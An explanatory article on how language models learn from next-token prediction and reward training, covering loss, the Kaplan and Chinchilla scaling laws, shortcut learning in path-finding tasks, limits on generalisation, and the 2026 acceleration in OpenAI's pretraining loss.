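# How language models acquire abilities from incentives at scale, and whether scaling overcomes past limits

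## How language models are trained and how their progress is measured

A large language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside) that takes in text and returns a probability for each word that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers mostly train a model toward a simple goal, such as predicting the next word or reaching a correct answer, rather than teaching it skills like grammar or long multiplication one at a time. The training takes an enormous amount of computation, and developers test the model afterwards to find out what it can do. Some abilities that smaller models lacked have appeared in larger ones, and people disagree about which of today's failures larger models will overcome.

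### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model reads and predicts text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "the" is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several. A separate program, the tokenizer, divides the text into tokens and assigns each one a number from a fixed vocabulary.

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In this simplified example, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the phrase and runs the model again on the longer phrase. Chatbots produce all their text this way, including proofs and working programs.

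The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. Large models have billions or trillions of them; Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training then repeats the same steps a huge number of times. The model predicts the next token at every position in a passage, and software calculates an error score by comparing each prediction with the token that actually came next. In a method called gradient descent, the software uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to lower the score, then moves each one slightly in that direction. This training needs no human labels, because the text already contains the right answer at every position.

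### Loss

The error score is the loss. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69, and 0.01 costs 4.6, so being confidently wrong is expensive. For a passage of T tokens the loss is the average:

L = −(1/T) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token T)]

where each p is the probability of that token given everything before it. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the following probabilities, invented for the example:

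| Token | Text before it | Probability | Minus natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (start of text) | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | I | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | I really | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | I really like | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| **Average** | | | **2.53** |

The loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is 2.53. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 12.6, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens. If more training increased the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.20, the loss would fall to 1.96.

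Loss also measures compression. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. This is because, according to information theory, a good code can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. The chocolate sentence would take roughly 15 bits. Pachocki argues that most of the techniques behind modern AI only make use of what this one training process produces.

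Developers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training because a model could score well on passages it had memorised. In November 2026 OpenAI published such measurements for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed dataset from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the measurements. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

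A small fall in loss can make a long passage much more probable. Loss is an average of logarithms, so a fall of 0.156 multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.17 at a typical position. These factors multiply across tokens, so a 100-token passage becomes about six million times as probable.

Loss figures are comparable only when both the text and the tokenizer are the same. If a tokenizer treated "really like" as a single token, the model would give it a probability of 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. The probability of the whole sentence would not change, but the loss would rise from 2.53 to 3.38 because the same total would be averaged over three tokens instead of four. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that its chart may not correct for this. OpenAI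 also concedes that its held-out dataset is small. A trend within one company's models is probably more informative than a comparison between companies.

### The three stages

Training usually runs through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reward training. A single sum, 17 × 24, is enough to bring out how they differ.

In pretraining, the model receives a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and the loss is computed on every token. If the text includes the line "17 × 24 = 408", training on it raises the probability of "408" after "17 × 24 =". The line isn't labelled as arithmetic, and the loss doesn't favour learning a method of multiplying over memorising the answer. Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Given an exam question, it may well continue with a second exam question instead of an answer.

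Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the objective for reasoning tasks as maximising the log-probability of an expert's reasoning and final answer, given the question. This is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, applied only to the response. For 17 × 24, the expert might write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 408. Every step counts towards the score. An equally sound route, 17 × 25 − 17, gets no credit because the score measures likeness to the example. The examples supply the method, and the model has to learn to apply it to problems they did not include. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) attributes traits such as following instructions to this stage.

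Reward training, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), supplies a question but no worked solution, leaving the training process to find a method. The model produces its own attempts, an automatic check compares each final answer with 408, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. Before answering, the model typically writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought. *Native Reasoning Models* gives a formula for RLVR in which the reward depends only on the final answer, so the chain of thought can take any form. Both routes to 408 earn the full reward, as do a method no teacher would write down and faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

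Accounts of the last stage vary. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as preference alignment, in which people mark the better of two responses and training favours responses of that kind. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains that the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback comes from a second neural network trained on such judgements, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses fixed rules that compare an output with a reference answer. A rule that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit than a network that approximates human taste. But RLVR needs tasks with checkable answers, and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* found it still largely confined to formal domains in 2025.

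The stages also don't always run just once, in order. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarises the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made this kind of reasoning training famous. The recipe began with a small round of fine-tuning on selected examples of long reasoning, followed by large-scale reward training. Next came a new round of fine-tuning on the best outputs of the reward-trained model, so the model was partly imitating solutions found through reward training. More reward training followed.

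Pretraining loss is therefore a limited measure of a finished product. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss describes the raw pretrained model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. According to the reading of OpenAI's chart in Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Because pretraining loss does not capture these gains, researchers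 also score finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

### Compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb gives it for pretraining:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running the model on one token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those the rule counts only the parameters in use.

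Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That upper limit is about 17 times the training compute in the example above.

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, to its size, the amount of training data or the compute (number of operations) used in training. The relationship changes as methods improve, because a more efficient training method reaches a lower loss with the same compute. "Scale" can mean a bigger model, more text or more compute, so a claim about what scale will or won't fix should specify which.

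### Instruction and incentive

Most of what is puzzling about language models comes from a difference between two ways of training them. Fine-tuning on worked examples shows a model how to do a task, whereas reward training rewards the outcome without specifying the method.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of text that came from somebody else. The objective for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes as the expected reward over responses sampled from the model, uses text that the model itself produced. Imitation corrects the model at every token, but it pulls the model towards the example even when the example is bad. A reward doesn't tie the model to an example, but it gives much less information, since an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens receives only one number.

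Some developers now base their approach on this distinction. Microsoft (2026), in the technical report on its model MAI-Thinking-1, lists as its first design principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". Microsoft is objecting to distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another's outputs. It grants that distillation is faster but argues that intelligence acquired by imitation is harder to steer. The DeepSeek-R1 recipe, by contrast, starts with imitation, then uses rewards to improve the model further.

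Next-token prediction falls between the two. Formally, it is imitation, because it trains a model to assign higher probability to text that people wrote. But nobody chose that text to teach a particular skill. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of an arithmetic answer key containing "3 + 8 + 4 =", where the next token should be 15 and not 11. To predict it reliably, a model must either have stored that sum or have some way of adding. Being able to add therefore lowers the loss, even though the training objective doesn't specify addition or any other skill.

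Reinforcement learning can also use pretraining data. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* has the model predict a missing segment of ordinary internet text and computes a reward by comparing the prediction with the original. Han and colleagues (2025) go further in their position paper, *General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*, which proposes replacing next-token pretraining with reinforcement learning from scratch, starting on synthetic tasks. They suspect that current models entangle reasoning with knowledge, and that this is why the models' reasoning transfers poorly to new settings.

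Incentive-based training is a general term for training that rewards an outcome without specifying the skills the model needs to achieve it. Reward training fits this definition fully, and pretraining fits it partly. Both raise the question of how models acquire skills that nobody specified, and why lowering an average error should produce them.

Failure is hard to interpret when a model learns from incentives. If a model trained on worked examples cannot do something, an obvious possible cause is that the examples did not cover it. With incentives, the model may be too small, the training may have been too short, the incentive may never have encouraged the skill, or systems of that kind may be unable to learn it. Any of these can produce a score of zero on a test, so the score alone does not show whether a larger model would also fail.

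## Why a simple training goal might produce general skills

The best-known explanation of how incentives produce skills comes from Hyung Won Chung and Jason Wei, both OpenAI researchers at the time. Chung's version is an MIT talk, posted in 2024, titled *Don't teach. Incentivize.* It builds on the proverb about giving a man a fish or teaching him to fish. Chung adds a third option, which is to give the man a taste of fish and make him hungry. The man then has to work out how to fish for himself, and along the way he picks up patience and a feel for the weather, which help him with more than fishing. This is a slow way to teach a person, but Chung argues that developers can shorten the wait for a machine by using more compute.

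Chung treats next-token prediction as a weak incentive of this kind: a model that can translate or reason predicts text better, just as one that can add does. Together with Wei's account of what text contains, the argument goes like this:

1. A large body of text contains an enormous number of different tasks.
2. Learning skills that many tasks share takes up less of a model's capacity than memorising each task separately.
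3. Given enough parameters and compute, training finds the cheaper solution.
4. So training on prediction produces general skills that nobody specified.

The argument is informal, and each step has exceptions.

### Many tasks in one

Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, describes next-word prediction on a large body of text as learning a huge number of tasks at once. He came to this view partly by reading through training data by hand. These are some of his examples:

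| What the prediction draws on | Text so far | Likely next word | Unlikely next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | In my free time, I like to | run | banana |
| Word meaning | I went to the zoo to see giraffes, lions, and | zebras | spoon |
| Knowledge of the world | The capital of Denmark is | Copenhagen | London |
| Judging sentiment | I was laughing the entire time, the movie was | good | bad |
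| Translating | The word for "pretty" in Spanish is | bonita | hola |

In *Stanford CS25*, a pair of course lectures, Wei and Chung add an example about where people are. Iroh goes to the kitchen to make tea, and Zuko stands next to him, thinking. If the text continues "Zuko left the", the next word should be more likely to be "kitchen" than "store".

Most real tokens are less tidy than this. Wei goes word by word through a sentence about the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Predicting that researchers proposed it in "2017" takes factual recall. The next token is a comma, so the task is comma prediction. Wei marks predicting the verb "relies", a little later, as possibly impossible, since dozens of other verbs would have fit.

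Text clearly contains a vast number of tasks, but we can't tell from the examples which method a model will learn for them. A model could predict "kitchen" by tracking Zuko's position or by repeating the only room mentioned so far. It could predict "zebras" because it knows what a zoo is or because the word often appears near "lions". Training rewards both methods equally whenever they give the same answer.

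Text also leaves out some tasks. Wei observes in *Scaling paradigms for large language models* that reasoning on the internet is mostly polished, but a model needs the stream of thought behind it, with wrong turns and second attempts. People rarely write that down, so a model trained to predict text gets little practice at it.

### When sharing is cheaper than storing

Addition shows why a general skill can take less storage than memorised answers. A model that memorised the sum of every pair of whole numbers below 1,000 would have to store a million answers. For numbers of up to ten digits there are 10²⁰ pairs, ten million times the number of tokens in a training set of 10 trillion, so no model could reliably add them from memory. The schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying works for every pair and takes only a few lines to state.

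Facts don't compress in this way. Knowing the capital of Denmark doesn't help a model predict the capital of Azerbaijan. Wei's extreme example is the sentence "Jason Wei's favorite color is", where skill can't supply the next word. So the claim that sharing a skill takes less capacity than storing separate answers holds only where tasks have a common structure. A language model has to learn both skills and facts with the same parameters.

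This competition for parameters is one of Wei's two explanations of why larger models predict better, both of which he calls "hand-wavy". A small model has room for only some facts, whereas a large one can also store obscure ones. His other explanation is that a small model has not yet mastered grammar and learns only simple correlations, while a large one has capacity left for complicated rules. In his slides he writes a model's overall accuracy as a weighted sum of its accuracy on each task, with made-up weights of 0.005 for knowledge and 0.0001 for mathematics, so an improvement in knowledge counts fifty times as much as the same improvement in mathematics. A model short of capacity would therefore gain more by using it for knowledge, and a general skill like mathematics would come late even if it needed little capacity.

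Some of the better evidence that large models learn general methods comes from in-context learning, in which a model continues a pattern from several worked examples in its prompt. For example, a prompt might contain five film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a sixth for the model to label. Early results were discouraging. Wei reports that GPT-3's performance barely fell when researchers gave the examples random labels, which suggests that GPT-3 mainly got the format and the list of possible labels from them.

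Researchers then reversed the labels, so that every glowing review in the prompt was labelled "negative". A model that relies on what it absorbed in training will still label the last review in the normal way, while one that takes its rule from the prompt will give the reversed answer and score badly against the true labels. Small models' scores didn't change, but those of large models, including Google's PaLM-540B, fell sharply because they were following the reversed rule. Text in which praise counts as negative must be rare, so memorised associations are a poor explanation of this result. The large models had learned something closer to working out the rule from the examples and applying it, which is a general skill.

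### Where training settles on a shortcut

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that training finds the easier solution. "Easier" can mean that a solution takes up less of the model's capacity, or that gradient descent can reach it more easily from the current parameters. Gradient descent makes small changes that each lower the loss, so the second meaning is what matters in practice. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a task in which the solution that takes up less capacity is not the one that gradient descent reaches more easily.

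The task is to find a path through a graph, which here means a set of numbered points (nodes) with one-way connections (edges) between them. Several separate paths lead out from a central starting node, like the arms of a star. A small example would have three arms:

- Start → 7 → 2 → 9
- Start → 4 → 1 → 6
- Start → 3 → 8 → 5

The model receives the nine edges as a list, not laid out in arms like this, along with the starting node and a goal, say 6. It has to write the path Start, 4, 1, 6. An easy method that always works is to trace the path backwards from the goal and then reverse it. Here, the only edge into node 6 comes from 1, and the only edge into 1 comes from 4, which connects to the start.

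Ordinary next-token training teaches the model a shortcut instead. This training, called teacher forcing, gives the model the correct answer up to each position and has it predict the next node. If the answer so far is "Start, 4", the model only has to find the edge that begins with 4, which leads to 1. The edge that begins with 1 then leads to 6. The model can follow these edges without looking at the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

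The shortcut fails only at the first step, where three edges lead out of the start and only the goal determines which is right. To get that step right, the model has to trace the whole path internally. It could have learned to do this from the later nodes, but the shortcut already predicts those perfectly, so they provide no further training signal. The model therefore has to learn the whole method from its error on a single token, with no partial credit for finding half the path. When the trained model generates a path on its own, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, which is usually the wrong one.

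The average loss understates this failure. In the three-arm example, a model that guesses the first node and gets the rest right has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, on the first node and zero on the other two, for an average of 0.37. If each arm had 20 nodes, the average would fall to 0.05, but the model would still reach the goal only a third of the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that both the Transformer and Mamba, a quite different network design, failed completely at the path task. The test graphs were new but of the same kind as the training graphs, so unfamiliar material can't explain the failure. The models had not learned to plan at all in this task. This differs from the more common complaint that small errors build up as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%, but a model with that problem may still have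 learned a good plan, and software that checks its work and backtracks could correct its errors.

This refutes the idea that training always finds the general solution when there is a simple one. The mechanism doesn't obviously depend on the model being small, since the shortcut fits the later nodes at any size. It is much less clear how much of this carries over to ordinary pretraining. The models in the experiment trained on one artificial task, whereas the argument from many tasks relies on variety. A shortcut that works for one kind of text may fail on many others, and something else in the corpus may teach the model to look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the same problem should affect writing a story, where the author needs to know the ending before writing the beginning, but they don't test this with an experiment.

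### How far the skills carry

A general skill should work in a new setting. Han and colleagues, who proposed replacing next-token pretraining, tested this with programming languages that hardly anyone uses. These included Brainf**k, which has eight single-character commands that do little more than move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract one, and Befunge, whose instructions sit on a grid and can be run in any of four directions. The tasks were elementary, such as copying or sorting a list. Language models' training data contains countless Python programs that sort, so if the models had learned the idea of sorting and not just how it looks in Python, a description of the new language should have been enough for them to sort in it.

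Improbable AI, the MIT laboratory behind the paper, reports that most models scored near 0% on sorting and copying in the eight-command language, even though the prompts gave the full syntax and demonstrations. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better. Han and colleagues take these results as support for their suspicion that the models' reasoning is tied to the settings in which they learned it.

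The result counts against the strong form of the argument, that training on many tasks is enough to produce skills that work anywhere. But the test is severe, because sorting a list with eight primitive commands takes a long program that a single wrong character can break. A model could understand sorting and still score zero. Improbable AI treats o1's better performance as a sign of the value of learning to reason from scratch, but OpenAI trained o1 by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. Its performance is therefore evidence for adding reward training, but it is much weaker evidence for dropping next-token prediction.

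Milder changes of setting also cause errors. Wu and colleagues (2024) asked models to write Python under the rule that lists count from 1 instead of 0. Several other languages count from 1, so the models' training data contained many examples of the convention. Many of the models still wrote ordinary Python.

McCoy and colleagues (2023) took a more systematic approach in *Embers of Autoregression*. They asked what mistakes to expect from a system trained only to predict likely text, and reasoned that it should do better when the correct output is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. The rot-13 cipher is a good test because the same decoding procedure works equally well on sense and nonsense. Each letter stands for the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, so "uryyb" decodes to "hello".

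GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sequence of words, but only 13% when it was a low-probability one. It had apparently learned a rough version of the general skill, combined with a strong bias towards likely sentences. A model that had simply learned to shift letters would have scored about the same on both kinds of message, and one that was only guessing plausible English would have got hardly any of the unlikely messages right. Zettlemoyer (2026), in *NLP and LMs*, a University of Washington lecture, presents this work as a case of training data limiting reasoning. He also lists the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

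McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1 in 2024. It did much better than earlier models in many cases, especially on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the text was likely. So reward training had reduced the effect of likelihood without removing it. This fits Chung's argument, because an incentive shapes a system towards whatever it rewards, and next-token prediction rewards learning what people usually write at least as much as it rewards reasoning.

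### Changing what the model predicts

If the failures come from the training goal, changing the goal should help. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this on the path task with what they call teacherless training, in which the model must predict the entire path at once and receives placeholder tokens instead of the correct answer so far. The model can't use the shortcut of looking up the edge that begins with 4, because the 4 is no longer in its input. In some of their settings, models trained this way learned the task. The models and data were otherwise ordinary, so the earlier failures did come from the training goal.

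Writing the answer backwards should also make the task easy. Going from goal to start, each node has only one edge leading into it, so looking up the next edge becomes the correct method rather than a shortcut. But this fix requires knowing in advance which order suits the problem, and most text doesn't come with that information. Predicting several tokens ahead is more general. Another variant has the model predict a summary of what follows, because the exact words far ahead are mostly unpredictable but their gist may not be.

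Another approach is to let the model reason before it predicts. Wei illustrates the need for this with a multiple-choice question that asks for the square of ((8−2)×3+4)³/8. The next token is the letter C, but finding it requires calculating 22³, dividing by 8 to get 1,331, and squaring that. In ordinary next-token training, the model has to predict the letter immediately. In *BOW* (2025), the model first writes out its reasoning about the context, and the prediction of the next word has to come from that reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards reasoning that makes the true next word more probable.

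Models trained this way became better at reasoning about the next word than models that continued with direct next-word training on the same kind of task. They also outperformed models trained by reinforcement learning with a stricter reward. Human reviewers found that the models' written reasoning used more of the clues in the context. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* describes a similar method that rewards models for predicting whole missing segments.

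These methods keep the most useful feature of pretraining, which is that any text can serve as an exercise with the answer attached. They also mostly build on ordinary pretraining. The *BOW* experiments started from models already trained to follow instructions, and a model with random parameters would have no reasoning to reward. The evidence so far favours improving on next-token prediction more than replacing it.

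### The Bitter Lesson

A second argument for simple training goals comes from the history of AI and doesn't depend on what text contains. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human knowledge of a problem. In chess and Go, researchers spent years encoding what strong players know, but the programs that won relied mainly on search and learning. Sutton described a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because adding human knowledge helped at first and was satisfying to do.

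Chung's Stanford lecture centres on this idea. He shows a chart from Sutton in which the computation that a fixed sum of money buys has grown about tenfold every five years for more than a century. At that rate, halving the computation a method needs gives the same gain as waiting about a year and a half. Chung also argues that the usual research strategy is fundamentally flawed, because researchers try to build their ideas of how people think into their methods when nobody knows how people think at that level of detail.

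He illustrates what happens next with two curves of performance against compute. The method with more built-in structure starts out ahead, then levels off because the structure limits it. The method with less structure hardly works at first but eventually overtakes it. One of his examples is the original Transformer, which had separate parts for reading the input and writing the output, a structure that suits translation. GPT-3 and its successors do not have this division and treat everything as a single stream of text.

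Chung argues that the best amount of structure depends on how much compute is available, so less is not always better. He draws a third curve for a method with even less structure, which improves sharply only with more compute than anyone can use today. In his view, the mistake is to leave structure in place once compute has grown. He thinks the research community often does this, because researchers can publish a paper for adding a clever component but usually not for removing one.

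This history is a good reason to be suspicious of hand-built components. It also fits the move from worked examples to rewards, which build in less of a person's idea of how to solve the problem. Even the path-finding failure fits, because showing the model the correct answer up to that point was a kind of help that stopped it from learning to plan.

The historical record is weaker evidence about the future than people sometimes claim. Some structure makes a method more efficient by a roughly constant factor, and it remains useful however cheap compute becomes. Only structure that limits performance loses in the end, and researchers often can't tell which kind they have until they reach the limit. The record is also selective, because people remember the general methods that eventually won and forget the ones that never took off. Chung remarks that what is better in the long term almost always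 looks worse now, but even if that is true, most things that look worse now are worse in the long term too.

The bitter lesson also ranks methods without predicting what any of them will be able to do. A general method could outperform every other method and still never learn to plan a path. The lesson rests on the falling price of computation, but language models also depend on human writing, and the supply of that doesn't grow tenfold every five years. Sutton criticizes language models partly for this reason, and Dwarkesh, in *thoughts on sutton*, describes the human data they depend on as "an inelastic hard-to-scale resource".

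## Scaling laws and what better prediction buys

Loss falls so regularly as training grows that a developer can estimate a model's loss before paying for the training run. The formulas for doing so, called scaling laws, estimate how well a model trained on a given budget will predict text, but not which abilities will come with better prediction. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that bear on which abilities emerge, and the two companies interpret them differently.

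### The 2020 law

The first widely used formulas come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues. Both men are now at Anthropic. They trained Transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that three power laws fitted the loss L:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, when only the size of the model holds it back
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, when only the amount of data does
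- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, when only compute does

N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. D is the number of training tokens. C is compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each), assuming the developer splits it optimally between model size and data. The large constants set the height of each curve and depend on the text and the tokenizer. The exponents set how steeply loss falls.

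The first formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and plenty of data, and about 2.19 for one with 3 billion. Each doubling of size lowers the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. The network's shape, such as its depth or width, made little difference within a broad range.

These curves can't continue forever, because they head towards a loss of zero, which would require text to be perfectly predictable. Kaplan and McCandlish expected them to flatten, and calculated that the compute law and the data law contradict each other at roughly a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

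### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built a floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict a writer's next word with certainty. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text.

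To test the formula they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For the size term, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,868, and 406.4 / 4,868 is 0.083. For the data term, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,517, and 410.7 / 2,517 is 0.163. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used slightly less compute, makes a good comparison:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
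|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| **Total loss** | **1.99** | **1.94** |

More scale could remove only about an eighth of Chinchilla's loss, 0.25 out of 1.94. Removing all of that 0.25 would make the right token about 28% more probable at a typical position. Even small differences in loss can matter a lot. Chinchilla's loss is less than 0.06 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60%.

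The predicted total loss is more trustworthy than its split between the floor and the removable part. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, refitted the formula to data points read off one of the original charts. Their floor is 1.82, and their fit gives Chinchilla a total of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.98. The total hardly changes, but the removable part shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16.

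A simple check favours the second fit. When a developer divides a fixed compute budget optimally, α times the size term equals β times the data term, since otherwise shifting some compute between model size and data would lower the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues designed Chinchilla to be balanced in this way. With their own constants, the two products are 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that Chinchilla had too little data for its compute budget. With the refitted constants, both are 0.028.

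Calling E "the part no model can remove" needs some care, because its value is extrapolated from Transformers trained on one body of text. Two teams working from the same experiments reached estimates of E that differ by 0.13, more than twice the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

### Why the two laws disagreed

The two papers disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. According to the 2020 paper, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed the earlier pattern, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with twenty for Chinchilla.

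Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the schedule for the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers normally lower this rate during a run. The 2020 runs all used the same schedule, so the loss partway through a run was higher than it would have been at the end of a run planned for that length. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

That explanation has not held up well. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected its methods one at a time. The learning-rate schedule mattered little. The gap came from ignoring the compute used by the network's last layer, using a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and using the same training settings at every size. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce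 and Song (2024) stressed the decision to leave the embedding table, which makes up a large share of a small model, out of the parameter count. Even if Chinchilla's law is right, measuring small models this way gives roughly the 2020 answer.

The 2020 formulas fitted the loss across many orders of magnitude, but they were a poor guide to building a large model because distortions that mattered only in small models had skewed the exponents.

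Developers no longer follow Chinchilla's recommendations closely. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that frontier models train for up to 100 times the Chinchilla optimum for their size. Reaching a given loss with a smaller model takes more training compute, but the model is cheaper to run, and developers run their models a great deal, both during reward training and for customers.

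### The abilities OpenAI matches to its losses

Pachocki's essay for OpenAI goes beyond a scaling law by matching models' losses, measured as log-perplexity on the company's held-out code, to their abilities. According to the overfeed.news summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

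These figures mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a 37% chance, GPT-4 40% and the third model 47%. The range where Pachocki expects the next advances corresponds to about 50%. All these losses are far below Chinchilla's supposed floor of 1.69, but they don't refute it, because code is more predictable than general text and the tokenizers differ.

*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) does not name the model with a loss of 0.76. It is probably GPT-6.2 Astra or a closely related model, since 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 for Astra. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732.

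Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to pass each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss is useful for this purpose because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and can still show improvement after models start scoring 100% on exams. Developers can also measure it before the later stages of training begin, which might give them early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

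The warning would be vague, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, objected in a post reproduced by Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki matched abilities to losses only after the abilities had appeared, and his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't name a specific ability whose absence would prove it wrong.

Another problem is that the losses are for base models, while the mathematical results came from finished ones. Between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, OpenAI introduced large-scale reward training and long chains of thought. Lower loss may well have been necessary for the mathematical results, but three points on a line can't show how much it contributed.

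### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is about seven times steeper than the first. Other reasonable fits give a factor between four and ten. This is a trend over time, not a scaling law. OpenAI's chart has dates on the horizontal axis, and Raschka would still like to see it with training compute instead. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from a bigger training run or a better method.

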